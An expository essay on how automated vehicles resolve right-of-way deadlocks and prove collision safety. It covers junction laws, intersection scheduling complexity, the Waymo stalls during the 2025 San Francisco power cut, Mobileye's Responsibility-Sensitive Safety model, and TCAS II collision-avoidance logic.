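Section 8 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) gives priority to whoever comes from the right, a rule German drivers know as "rechts vor links" (right before left). With four cars, it produces the same circle, in which each driver must wait for the one on the right. Under section 11, a driver who has priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires it, but another driver may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding. The four drivers therefore have to agree on who goes first.

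In the United States, state law determines right of way. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code applies the right-hand rule when "two vehicles" enter from different highways at the same time, and it has no separate rule for four. New York's law also refers to two vehicles, but they need only enter at "approximately the same time". That wording allows for human judgement, but it also introduces the tolerance that produced the three-car cycle.

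The Californian rules keep everyone waiting, but a programmer cannot solve the problem by choosing another country's rules. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, formalised three junction rules from the UK Highway Code. Under one, drivers are to look all around and not cross until there is a safe gap. If four cars are standing at an empty junction, each has a safe gap, so under that rule alone all four may go at once.

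The California handbook also warns drivers never to assume that others will give way, and to yield when this helps prevent a collision. Mobileye's safety model includes a similar principle, that right of way is given, not taken. Such caution prevents crashes, but it cannot end a deadlock, because all the drivers are already yielding.

### Gestures, tie-breaks and random waits

Drivers usually settle who goes first by looking at one another. John Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, told Richtel and Dougherty (2015) that drivers make eye contact and agree on the spot who has the right of way. Their New York Times article, *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, also appeared in The Irish Times as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*. Gestures work if drivers can see each other and interpret a wave in the same way. Lee asked where the eyes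 are in an autonomous vehicle.

An extra rule could also break the tie, for example by letting the car from the north go first when all four approaches are tied. A programmer could add that in a line or two, but every driver would have to know the rule and recognise the tie. If a van hides the southern car from the northern driver, that driver sees no four-way tie and keeps waiting for the car to the right. The three-car cycles would also need their own tie-breaks.

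Random waiting requires less agreement. Suppose each of the four cars waits a random whole number of seconds from 0 to 9, and then goes if nobody else has moved. The probability that exactly one car draws the lowest number is

4 × (9³ + 8³ + … + 1³) / 10⁴ = 0.81.

If two or more cars start together, they stop and draw new waiting times. The probability that two rounds in a row fail is less than 4%. The method assumes that every car can see within a second that another has started, and many human drivers would need longer. The waiting times also have to be independent, because four cars running the same software with the same fixed delay would all start together.

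### Creeping forward, and Google's early cars

A driver can also edge forward to claim a turn. Google's engineers adopted this method after finding that their cars yielded too readily. According to Richtel and Dougherty, a Google car in a 2009 test could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, while they kept inching forward.

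Unlike the cycles described above, this failure could have happened even when the order of the cars was clear. The software was waiting for other drivers to behave in a way they usually don't. Its rule would have worked if every driver had followed the rules exactly.

By 2011 the engineers had changed the car's behaviour. *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011) reports a talk that Sebastian Thrun and Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, gave at a robotics conference. At a four-way intersection, the car first yielded according to the rules. If the other drivers did not yield in return, it moved forward a little to signal that it was going to cross. Urmson said that a robot car could not drive in the real world without such behaviour.

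Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing the software for Google's self-driving cars, wanted the cars to be "assertive" but not aggressive, since other drivers take advantage of a car that always yields (Johnson 2014, *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*). Google was still working on this in 2015, when a spokeswoman said the program let the car inch forward while looking for signs that other drivers were letting it go.

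Creeping relies on other drivers understanding the movement and on someone giving way, as human drivers often do. Two automated cars with the same program might creep, notice each other and stop, and then repeat this, unless the program includes a random wait or something else that makes the cars behave differently. Google's cars were then rare enough that they would seldom have met each other at a junction, so their experience provides little evidence about that case.

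### Scheduling the whole intersection

A central scheduler removes the need to negotiate. The cars report their positions, speeds and routes to a computer, which gives each one a time to enter. This breaks all the cycles above, because the computer can choose any safe order.

Which order the rule sets matters less than whether it sets one, because without an order the cars could wait indefinitely. Suppose each car in the three-car example needs the intersection to itself for 3 seconds. If the cars go in order of arrival, their waiting times add up to 7.8 seconds. In the worst of the six possible orders, assuming no needless gaps, they add up to 10.2 seconds.

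Finding a safe schedule for many moving cars is harder. Colombo and Del Vecchio, in *Efficient Algorithms for Collision Avoidance at Intersections* (2012), treated the intersection as a machine that can handle one job at a time. In simplified form, car i has an earliest possible entry time rᵢ, a latest possible entry time dᵢ and a crossing time pᵢ. The latest time exists because the cars in the model keep moving forward and cannot stop and wait. A collision is avoidable if there are entry times tᵢ such that

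rᵢ ≤ tᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every car,

and the intervals from tᵢ to tᵢ + pᵢ do not overlap.

Colombo and Del Vecchio proved that deciding whether such times exist is NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly as the number of cars grows. The problem becomes much easier if all cars take the same time to cross. They used this to build an approximate method whose running time grows polynomially with the number of cars. The method is cautious, so it may override drivers who could have crossed safely.

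The problem is still hard when cars can stop but have deadlines. *On the Complexity of an Unregulated Traffic Crossing* (Dasler and Mount, 2015) models vehicles as line segments that move along straight lanes at any speed from zero up to a limit. Each vehicle has a deadline for reaching its goal. Dasler and Mount proved that deciding whether all the vehicles can meet their deadlines without colliding is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check.

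The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a traffic problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for its variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. A pair of vehicles represents each variable, and each vehicle has one unit of time to spare. Crossing vehicles force one of the pair to use its spare time at the start and the other at the end, and which one waits first represents true or false. Further vehicles carry these values to places where a collision is unavoidable if all three alternatives in a condition are false. Any fast method for planning the traffic would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

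The layout in the proof is much more complicated than an ordinary crossroads, with many crossing lanes and very tight deadlines. The problem is easy when the traffic in one direction keeps a fixed speed, as on a main road with priority. Dasler and Mount give an algorithm for this case that plans the rest of the traffic in time proportional to n log n for n vehicles. Polynomial-time methods also exist for scheduling platoons of automated cars through a single crossing of two-way traffic.

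An NP-hard problem may still be practical to solve at realistic sizes. *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (2015) extends the machine model to intersections with several points where paths cross. This problem is also NP-hard, but commercial optimisation software can solve it. If four cars share one space, a computer can check all 24 possible orders almost instantly. With 20 cars there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the computer would need a method that avoids checking each one.

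At an ordinary crossroads, the main obstacle to central scheduling is getting every road user to take part. *Supervisory Control for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Colombo and Del Vecchio) accounts for cars that the scheduler cannot control by keeping the intersection empty while they might cross. This makes the method usable in mixed traffic, but the controlled cars have to wait longer. The method also requires the scheduler to have information about the uncontrolled cars and its equipment to keep working when the power fails.

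### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Drivers in California should treat a dark signal as a stop sign on every approach, so hundreds of automated cars had to rely on four-way-stop rules.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car could also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its service was small. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless taxis, Waymo said that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. It also said that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

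A single car at a dark signal can reasonably ask remote staff for an extra check, because the delay is short and the check may prevent a crash. During the power cut, however, much of the fleet met dark signals at the same time. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the cars handled the early stages without much trouble, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, the remote staff could not keep up with the requests.

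Waiting times can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two cars a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front.

Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025). City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. It did not reveal how many cars had stalled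 (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), so nobody outside the company can compare the failures with the 7,000 successful crossings.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is fair if each car did what its designers intended. But waiting for an answer was one of the cars' rules, and whether it was a good rule depended on how many other cars were following it.

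The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A car stuck behind another can't use permission to cross until the car in front moves. Remote staff who treat each car as independent may therefore answer requests in the wrong order. Smith offered this as a possible explanation, without inside knowledge of how Waymo manages its requests.

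Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests for remote help during known power cuts, but not when some other event makes the whole fleet need help at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Jain also said that Waymo could add remote staff as demand rose, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Extra staff would help with any kind of request if they were available quickly enough and the cars could still reach them. Smith noted that if the power cut had also brought down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help.

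## Mobileye's safety model and its proof for many cars

The handbook rules for a crossroads work for two cars but can fail for three or four. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, also consists of rules for pairs of road users. Mobileye chose its definitions so that a car can obey all the rules at once, and proved that no collisions occur if every road user follows them.

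RSS does not choose where the car goes. It sets limits on the planner's commands, whatever method the planner uses.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They estimated the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles, and testers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Waymo's driverless fleet has driven a little over 200 million miles, less than 1% of that distance.

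### Five rules

The model starts from five rules in ordinary language:

1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not recklessly cut in front of other drivers.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing another accident.

The rules express the duty of care, a principle of tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A program cannot apply the word "reasonable", so each rule needs a formal specification. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their version to match how people understand the law and to allow normal driving, because a timid car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. They also wanted to be able to prove that a car complies, which is difficult because an action that looks harmless may lead to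 an accident much later, when it is too late to escape.

### The safe distance

For the first rule, they worked out how far a car must stay behind the car in front. They assumed an unfavourable case, in which the leader brakes hard while the follower speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

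- v, the follower's speed
- u, the leader's speed
- ρ, the follower's response time
- a, the most the follower may accelerate during the response time
- b, the least braking the follower must apply after that
- B, the hardest braking the follower must expect from the leader

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

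Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives these values of a, b and B as an example. The leader can stop in 25 metres. The table shows how the safe distance depends on the follower's response time.

| Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 50.0 m | 25.0 m |
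| 0.5 s | 10.3 m | 55.1 m | 40.4 m |
| 1.5 s | 32.3 m | 66.1 m | 73.4 m |

Responding one second sooner shortens the safe distance by 33 metres. Of this, 20 metres is the distance a car covers in a second at 20 m/s. The rest arises because a follower that responds later has more time to speed up before it brakes.

A car that responded instantly would still need a gap of 25 metres, because it is only required to brake half as hard as the leader might. Stronger braking shortens the gap more here than a faster response does. If the follower could guarantee braking at 8 m/s², it would need only 12.8 metres, even with a response time of 0.5 seconds.

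### The proper response and the proof

Two cars in the same lane are in a dangerous situation when the gap between them is shorter than the safe distance. "Dangerous" is a technical term here, and a collision may still be unlikely.

RSS then requires a "proper response". During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not move off while the gap is unsafe. The leader must not brake harder than B.

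The proof that the follower never hits the leader is an induction, an argument that covers a whole drive by repeating one step:

1. Start at a moment when the gap is safe. If it stays safe, the cars cannot collide, because they would have to come too close before they could touch.
2. Otherwise, there is a first moment when the gap becomes unsafe. At that moment it equals the safe distance, so the follower can stop in time by giving the proper response, even if the leader brakes at B.
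3. The response continues until the gap is safe again or the follower stops. A stopped follower waits for a safe gap before moving off.
4. The cars are then back at a safe moment without having collided, and the argument starts again.

The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop. This is enough if the follower brakes less hard than the leader, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

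A car following this rule only has to check the current gap and speeds. Hasuo describes this as reducing a question about future safety to a condition the car can check now.

On a road with several lanes, cars also need a safe sideways distance. This distance leaves room for both cars to drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting. A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both unsafe, since a collision requires the cars to be close in both directions.

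The distance that became unsafe last determines the response. A car that closes up on another in its lane must brake. If two cars are side by side and one drifts over, neither may keep moving towards the other, so the drifting car must stop drifting. This is how RSS specifies the rule against reckless cutting in.

### Combining the responses to many road users

A car with six road users around it works out a response to each one separately and then obeys the strictest limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation because it connects the car to each road user but leaves out the connections among those users.

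This works because the responses never conflict. In the example, a vehicle ahead can require the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and a vehicle behind can only require it not to brake harder than 8 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both, however many vehicles there are. Similarly, a neighbour on the left can require the car to stop drifting left, and one on the right can require it to stop drifting right. The car satisfies both by not drifting either way.

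On the narrow street described earlier, three rules together left the car with no permitted action because one of them banned hard braking. RSS does not ban hard braking. If a truck is too close behind, the truck has to drop back, and the car may still brake for a pedestrian.

If a designer added the earlier rule about speeding up for a fast truck behind, the responses could conflict again, because the car could have to accelerate for the truck and brake for the leader at the same time. The rule would sometimes prevent a crash, but the designer would have to consider all the vehicles together, because how much the car can safely speed up depends on what the leader does, and that depends on the traffic ahead. The proof would also need a different method, because the current one treats each pair of vehicles separately.

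### Crossing routes

Roads that merge or cross create another conflict, because "forwards" and "sideways" mean different directions on different routes. Suppose a car has one neighbour on a straight route and another on a route that curves away. If the car's duty to each neighbour is measured along that neighbour's route, the car must go straight for one and follow the curve for the other.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove the conflict by making each car respond along its own route. The car may have to slow down along that route or stop drifting across it, and it can do both at once. In the example, it brakes for one neighbour and stops drifting towards the other.

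The model also has to specify which car slows down. It checks the following conditions in order, and the cars are at a safe distance if any one holds.

| Condition | Response when the distance becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| Any car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other's route | The car without priority brakes and the other drives normally |
| One car is in front, and the other could stop behind it | The car behind brakes |
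| The cars cannot reach the same point at the same time | Both cars brake |

For example, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and the same accelerations as before, a car approaching a main road from a side road at 10 m/s needs 20.4 metres to stop. As long as the car is farther than that from the main road, a driver on the main road can carry on normally.

Priority is "given, not taken", which means it does not entitle a driver to hit someone. If a car gets stuck in a junction after its light turns red, drivers with a green light must still brake for it if they have room.

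The same scheme covers pedestrians, with different numbers. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerations of 2 m/s², so a car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away.

### People and cars out of sight

RSS lets a car assume that road users it cannot see stay within reasonable speed limits, which can vary with the place and with who has priority. Without this assumption, the car could never pull out past a building, because another car might be coming from behind the building at any speed.

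Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a child behind a parked car in the same way, and let the designer assume that the child will not dash out in front of the self-driving car. On 24th Street in Santa Monica, that assumption would probably have allowed the Waymo to pass the queue at 17 mph. If the designer had assumed that a hidden child near a school might run, the car would have had to go more slowly. RSS therefore turns the regulators' question about caution into a choice of number, which someone still has to make.

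### What the theorem promises

The main theorem is that no collisions can occur if all road users give the proper response to everyone they can see and make only the permitted assumptions about those they cannot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". The proof for many cars applies the two-car argument to each pair and relies on no car ever having to give contradictory responses.

The theorem does not guarantee that a car following the rules will avoid a crash when other drivers break them. If the vehicles surrounding a car on a highway close in, nothing it does can prevent a crash. This does not contradict the theorem, because at least one of the other drivers has broken a rule. RSS guarantees only that the surrounded car is not responsible.

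Human drivers would routinely break the rules. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and the values used above, a driver at 20 m/s has to stay 73 metres back, a gap of 3.7 seconds, but a driver who follows the common two-second rule is only 40 metres back. The condition that everyone complies is therefore likely to fail on any busy road, at least with these values.

Even the assignment of responsibility has a gap. Suppose one car is following another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle that the follower could not see. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stopped vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader had kept a safe distance. The leader had not, but it was not in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear who is to blame.

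The theorem also doesn't guarantee that cars will make progress. If all the cars at a crossroads yield to one another, they never collide, but none of them gets through. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of the RSS rules into a logic of obligations and concluded that the third rule should also require that some car be given the right of way. They treat this as a duty of the whole group, since no single driver can ensure it.

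### Limits on evasive manoeuvres

The fifth rule applies when another road user breaks the rules. Suppose a neighbour on the right drifts into the car's lane and keeps coming. The car's basic duty is only to avoid drifting right itself. The fifth rule also requires it to brake or move left if it has a manoeuvre that meets these conditions:

- If the neighbour carries on as it is, the manoeuvre avoids the collision and ends at a safe distance.
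- When the manoeuvre begins, it respects the car's basic duties to all other road users.
- It stays within the normal limits on acceleration, so the car never brakes harder than B.

If moving left would break the car's duty to a vehicle on that side, the car must brake instead. If no manoeuvre meets all the conditions, the fifth rule requires nothing more.

This in effect ranks the basic duties above the duty to make up for other people's mistakes. It also allows a weaker version of the rule about fast followers, in which a car can be required to speed up to escape a truck only if it can do so without breaking its duty to the leader.

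"Causing another accident" has a narrow meaning here. If the car brakes for the drifting neighbour and a truck hits it from behind, the car has followed the rules, because the truck should have kept its distance. This definition keeps the rules consistent, but it doesn't account for how likely the truck driver is to respond. A human driver who saw the truck in the mirror might brake more gently.

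Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that RSS lets a car contribute to crashes between other people. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind do the same, until a third driver runs into the second. RSS does not forbid this because it considers only the car's own possible collisions. In their logic, deliberately failing to refrain from causing a crash is the same as causing it.

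The repeated braking would be harmless if every driver kept the RSS distance, and the third driver is at fault for following too closely. But the objection still matters on real roads, where many people follow too closely. The formal argument is narrower than the example because it concerns actions that guarantee a crash, and the third driver could usually still avoid one.

### Ice, slopes and worn brakes

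The proof assumes that the follower can brake at b and that the leader cannot brake harder than B. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how far a real car can determine whether these assumptions hold. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast.

Braking depends on the slope, the wear on the brakes, the tyres and the road surface under each tyre. A car in a bend has less grip left for braking. The leader may have better tyres or brakes than the follower expects. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

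The safe distance depends heavily on how hard each car is assumed to brake. Koopman and colleagues calculated it for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds. If the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is 9.8 m/s²) and the leader at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the follower may manage as little as 0.05 g on ice while the leader can exceed 1 g, the distance is 727 metres. Always keeping 727 metres back would be impractical, but if a car assumes a dry road, its safety proof does not hold on ice.

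Their answer is to divide the conditions in which a car operates into many small sets, which they call micro-ODDs (micro operational design domains). One set might cover flat, dry roads and another steep, icy ones. Each set has its own braking limits, and so its own safe distance and proof. The car switches between sets using evidence such as the temperature or an approaching bridge. A set can also cover behaviour, so the car could switch to a very low speed when a ball rolls into the street, in case a child follows.

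The proof then holds if the car has selected the right set. This separates what engineers have proved from what the car has inferred, though the uncertainty remains. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching to future work, and an unexpected patch of ice is still a danger.

They also found a case that the original formula misses. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² but the leader only at 4. The follower has a response time of 1 second and, for simplicity, does not accelerate. The formula gives

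20 + 25 − 50 = −5,

so the safe distance is zero. But the leader slows for a full second before the follower responds, and the gap shrinks by 2 metres. It shrinks by another 2 metres before the follower's speed drops to the leader's. The follower therefore needs a gap of more than 4 metres, even though it would stop well short of the leader's stopping point.

The original proof assumed that the follower brakes less hard than the leader, which isn't true in this example. Koopman and colleagues easily fixed the problem by adding a term for such cases. But the example shows that a correct proof can mislead an engineer who applies the formula when the proof's assumptions don't hold.

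### Sensing errors

The proof also assumes that the car correctly measures every road user's position and speed. A designer can allow for small errors by adding a margin to the safe distance, but no margin helps if the car fails to detect a pedestrian. The Uber car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg early but predicted the wrong path for her, so a safe-distance rule that relied on that prediction might not have triggered a response until very late.

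Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that engineers can test sensing on recorded data, because the car's decisions affect what its sensors see much less than they affect how other drivers behave. They propose separate sensing systems that can each detect any object. If two independent systems each made a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour only once in a billion hours. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check each system's rate of dangerous mistakes.

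That calculation depends on the systems failing independently. Heavy rain or an unusual object might cause both to fail at once, which would make simultaneous failures much more common than the calculation predicts. Hasuo describes research on rules that tolerate errors in measured positions and on using a neural network's confidence scores, but treats perception as needing further work.

### Caution and who chooses the numbers

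A long safe distance also reduces how much traffic a road can carry. At 20 m/s, a lane of 4.5-metre cars carries about 1,600 cars an hour with 40-metre gaps, but only about 920 with 73-metre gaps. Other drivers may also cut into a long gap, which forces the car to drop back again.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved that for two cars in a lane, any distance shorter than the formula's would allow a collision in the worst case. A designer who wants shorter gaps must therefore change the assumptions or allow a different response. Hasuo mentions an extension that permits a shorter gap by letting the car swerve as well as brake. But a swerve needs free space alongside, so the response to the car ahead may then depend on other vehicles.

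A lower B gives shorter gaps, but more leaders will brake harder than B. In the example with a response time of 0.5 seconds, the safe distance is 40 metres when B = 8 m/s², and it would be 65 metres if the follower had to allow for a leader that stops instantly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. This is reasonable, since a manufacturer could otherwise make its cars compliant by choosing lenient values. Because the values come from outside the theorem, it cannot show whether they are right. If regulators chose a B that many cars exceed, the proof would still be valid but the roads would be less safe.

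IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses part of this problem. Hasuo describes the work towards it as a notable effort to use RSS to define the limits of a manufacturer's responsibility. The standard covers the kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It does not set the values, so manufacturers and regulators still have to agree on them.

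### Machine-checked proofs and fallback rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and for crossing routes they mostly state that the earlier argument still works. A proof-checking program is less likely to accept a mistake. Strauss and Mitsch used one called KeYmaera X, which handles systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

Their main step was to find a condition that remains true throughout the drive. For two cars going the same way, it is

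x₁ + v₁² / 2b ≤ x₂ + v₂² / 2B,

where x₁ and v₁ are the follower's position and speed, and x₂ and v₂ are the leader's. In words, the point where the follower could stop is never beyond the point where the leader could. They proved a similar result for two cars driving towards each other. They left sideways movement to future work, because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping first, so the same argument does not carry over directly.

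They also generated a monitor from the model, a program that checks whether a simulated car obeys the model. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision.

These results do not amount to a machine-checked proof for ordinary traffic. Hasuo notes that engineers formulate and prove RSS rules separately for each type of scenario, and that the number of scenarios is huge. A rule set made this way is correct where it applies but does not cover every scenario.

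One practical answer is to combine the proved rules with a more capable planner. The planner drives as long as the safety condition holds, and a simple controller takes over with the proper response when the condition is about to fail. In a scenario without a proved rule, the planner stays in control by default, but this default, like "otherwise, brake", has not been proved safe.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic for proving that such arrangements are safe, including ones with several layers. The paper applies it to a car that has to cross traffic and stop at a chosen place on the roadside. One rule gets the car there safely, but only if the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car falls back on the ordinary RSS rule, which avoids a collision but may not get the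 car to its stopping place. This fallback has a similar purpose to a fail-safe trajectory. With the logic, Eberhart and colleagues could prove which guarantees still hold after the first assumption fails.

### Dividing the work among cooperating vehicles

RSS specifies in advance who must respond. Vehicles that can communicate could instead divide the work according to who can avoid the collision most easily. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) presents such a method for groups of aircraft or robots.

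Each vehicle limits its acceleration to keep a minimum distance from each neighbour. These pairwise limits are more likely to conflict as the number of neighbours grows, so each pair of vehicles that is getting too close holds an auction. Each vehicle in the pair calculates how much it would have to change its planned acceleration to avoid the other, and bids the square of that change. If one would need to change by 1 m/s² and the other by 3 m/s², the bids are 1 and 9, and the first takes responsibility.

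In every active pair, at least one vehicle is responsible for avoiding the other. These responsibilities can form a circle, in which A avoids B, B avoids C and C avoids A. Unlike a circle of yielding cars, this circle need not bring anyone to a stop, because each vehicle only has to adjust its course. Autenrieb and Spiller simulated groups of 3, 8 and 20 vehicles in a square with 6-metre sides, and the vehicles kept their distance from each other.

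Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, gave the task to a central program. Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if vehicle i must avoid vehicle j and 0 otherwise, and let Jᵢⱼ be the cost to vehicle i of doing so. The program minimises the total of Jᵢⱼzᵢⱼ, subject to

zᵢⱼ + zⱼᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair.

In a simulation, 100 vehicles all reached their destinations in 7.5 seconds, compared with 22.6 seconds when every vehicle responded to every close neighbour. Most of the delay in the second case came from several vehicles reacting to the same conflict, like two people stepping aside in the same direction.

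Autenrieb and colleagues also proved that the vehicles never collide, but they assumed that each vehicle can carry out all its assigned duties at once. With many road users, this is the hardest part to guarantee. The program treats the penalty for each duty as independent of the others, so in effect it picks the vehicle with the lower penalty in each pair. It could give one vehicle several duties that are easy on their own but impossible to carry out together. The simulation did not test this, because it placed no limit on how hard the vehicles could accelerate.

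The simulated vehicles were points that could accelerate in any direction, whereas a car cannot move directly sideways and has limited grip. Pedestrians, cyclists and most human drivers could not take part in the auction, so an automated car in mixed traffic would still need rules like those of RSS for dealing with them.

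## Aircraft collision-avoidance logic and its completeness checks

Airliners already coordinate by radio to avoid each other, using the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which entered regular service in 1990 and which the United States requires on airliners with more than 30 seats. It is a last resort when air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. In 1996, researchers checked its written rules for gaps and contradictions. In 2002, two airliners with working TCAS collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted the device's.

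### How TCAS II chooses its advice

*Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), a booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the logic. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply. The replies give each aircraft's distance and direction and usually its altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS can warn the pilot but cannot recommend a manoeuvre.

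TCAS measures danger mainly in time. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed, and the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory at 48 seconds, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, when two aircraft closing at 900 knots are about 16 km apart, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend".

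If this formula were used alone, two aircraft closing at only 20 knots would get within about 360 metres of each other before the time fell to 35 seconds. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, which at these altitudes is 1.1 nautical miles (2 km), and a similar minimum for altitude.

To choose a direction, TCAS projects both a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute. It chooses a direction that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude if that gives enough separation, and otherwise the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the mildest sufficient advisory. If the other aircraft manoeuvres, TCAS can strengthen or reverse the advisory.

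When both aircraft have TCAS II, the first device to select "up" sends a message that restricts the other to "down". Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment, and the device with the higher transponder address then reverses its selection. Four cars that reach a crossroads at the same time have no comparable number for breaking the tie.

With three or more aircraft, TCAS looks for one advisory, or a combination, that keeps its own aircraft clear of all the others. For example, if one threat is above and another below, it can combine "do not climb" with "do not descend", so the pilot flies level. The FAA acknowledges that the result may not give the intended separation from every aircraft.

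A manoeuvre may also bring an aircraft close to a third one that was no threat before. Early FAA studies found that 90% of conflicts required an altitude change of less than 300 feet, and concluded that this risk was remote. In service, pilots often changed altitude by much more than that and disrupted controllers' work, so a later version of the logic was designed to keep the changes smaller. The FAA's safety studies still put near-collisions with TCAS at less than a tenth of the number without it, although TCAS causes a few itself.

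### A test for gaps and overlaps

In 1996 Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published a method for automatically checking requirements like these, and tried it on TCAS II. Leveson's research group had written the TCAS requirements as a state machine. The system is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each move to another state, called a transition, has a condition.

Suppose the transitions out of a state have conditions g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. They are complete if

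g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

is true for every input (∨ means "or"), so that at least one transition always applies. They are consistent if gᵢ ∧ gⱼ is false for every input and every two different transitions, so that no two ever apply together.

Here is an invented device in its monitoring state. The time to closest approach is t seconds, and the other aircraft is h feet higher (h is negative if it is lower).

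| Next step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Keep monitoring | t > 35 |
| Advise "descend" | t < 35 and h ≥ 0 |
| Advise "climb" | t < 35 and h ≤ 0 |

Joining the three conditions with "or" gives t ≠ 35, so the table has a gap at exactly 35 seconds. Joining the last two with "and" gives t < 35 and h = 0, so they overlap when the aircraft are at the same altitude. Changing both "t < 35" conditions to "t ≤ 35" closes the gap, and changing "h ≤ 0" to "h < 0" removes the overlap.

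The repaired table passes both tests but is still incorrect. If two aircraft at the same altitude use it, both descend. The tests check one aircraft's table and do not cover what happens when another aircraft follows the same table.

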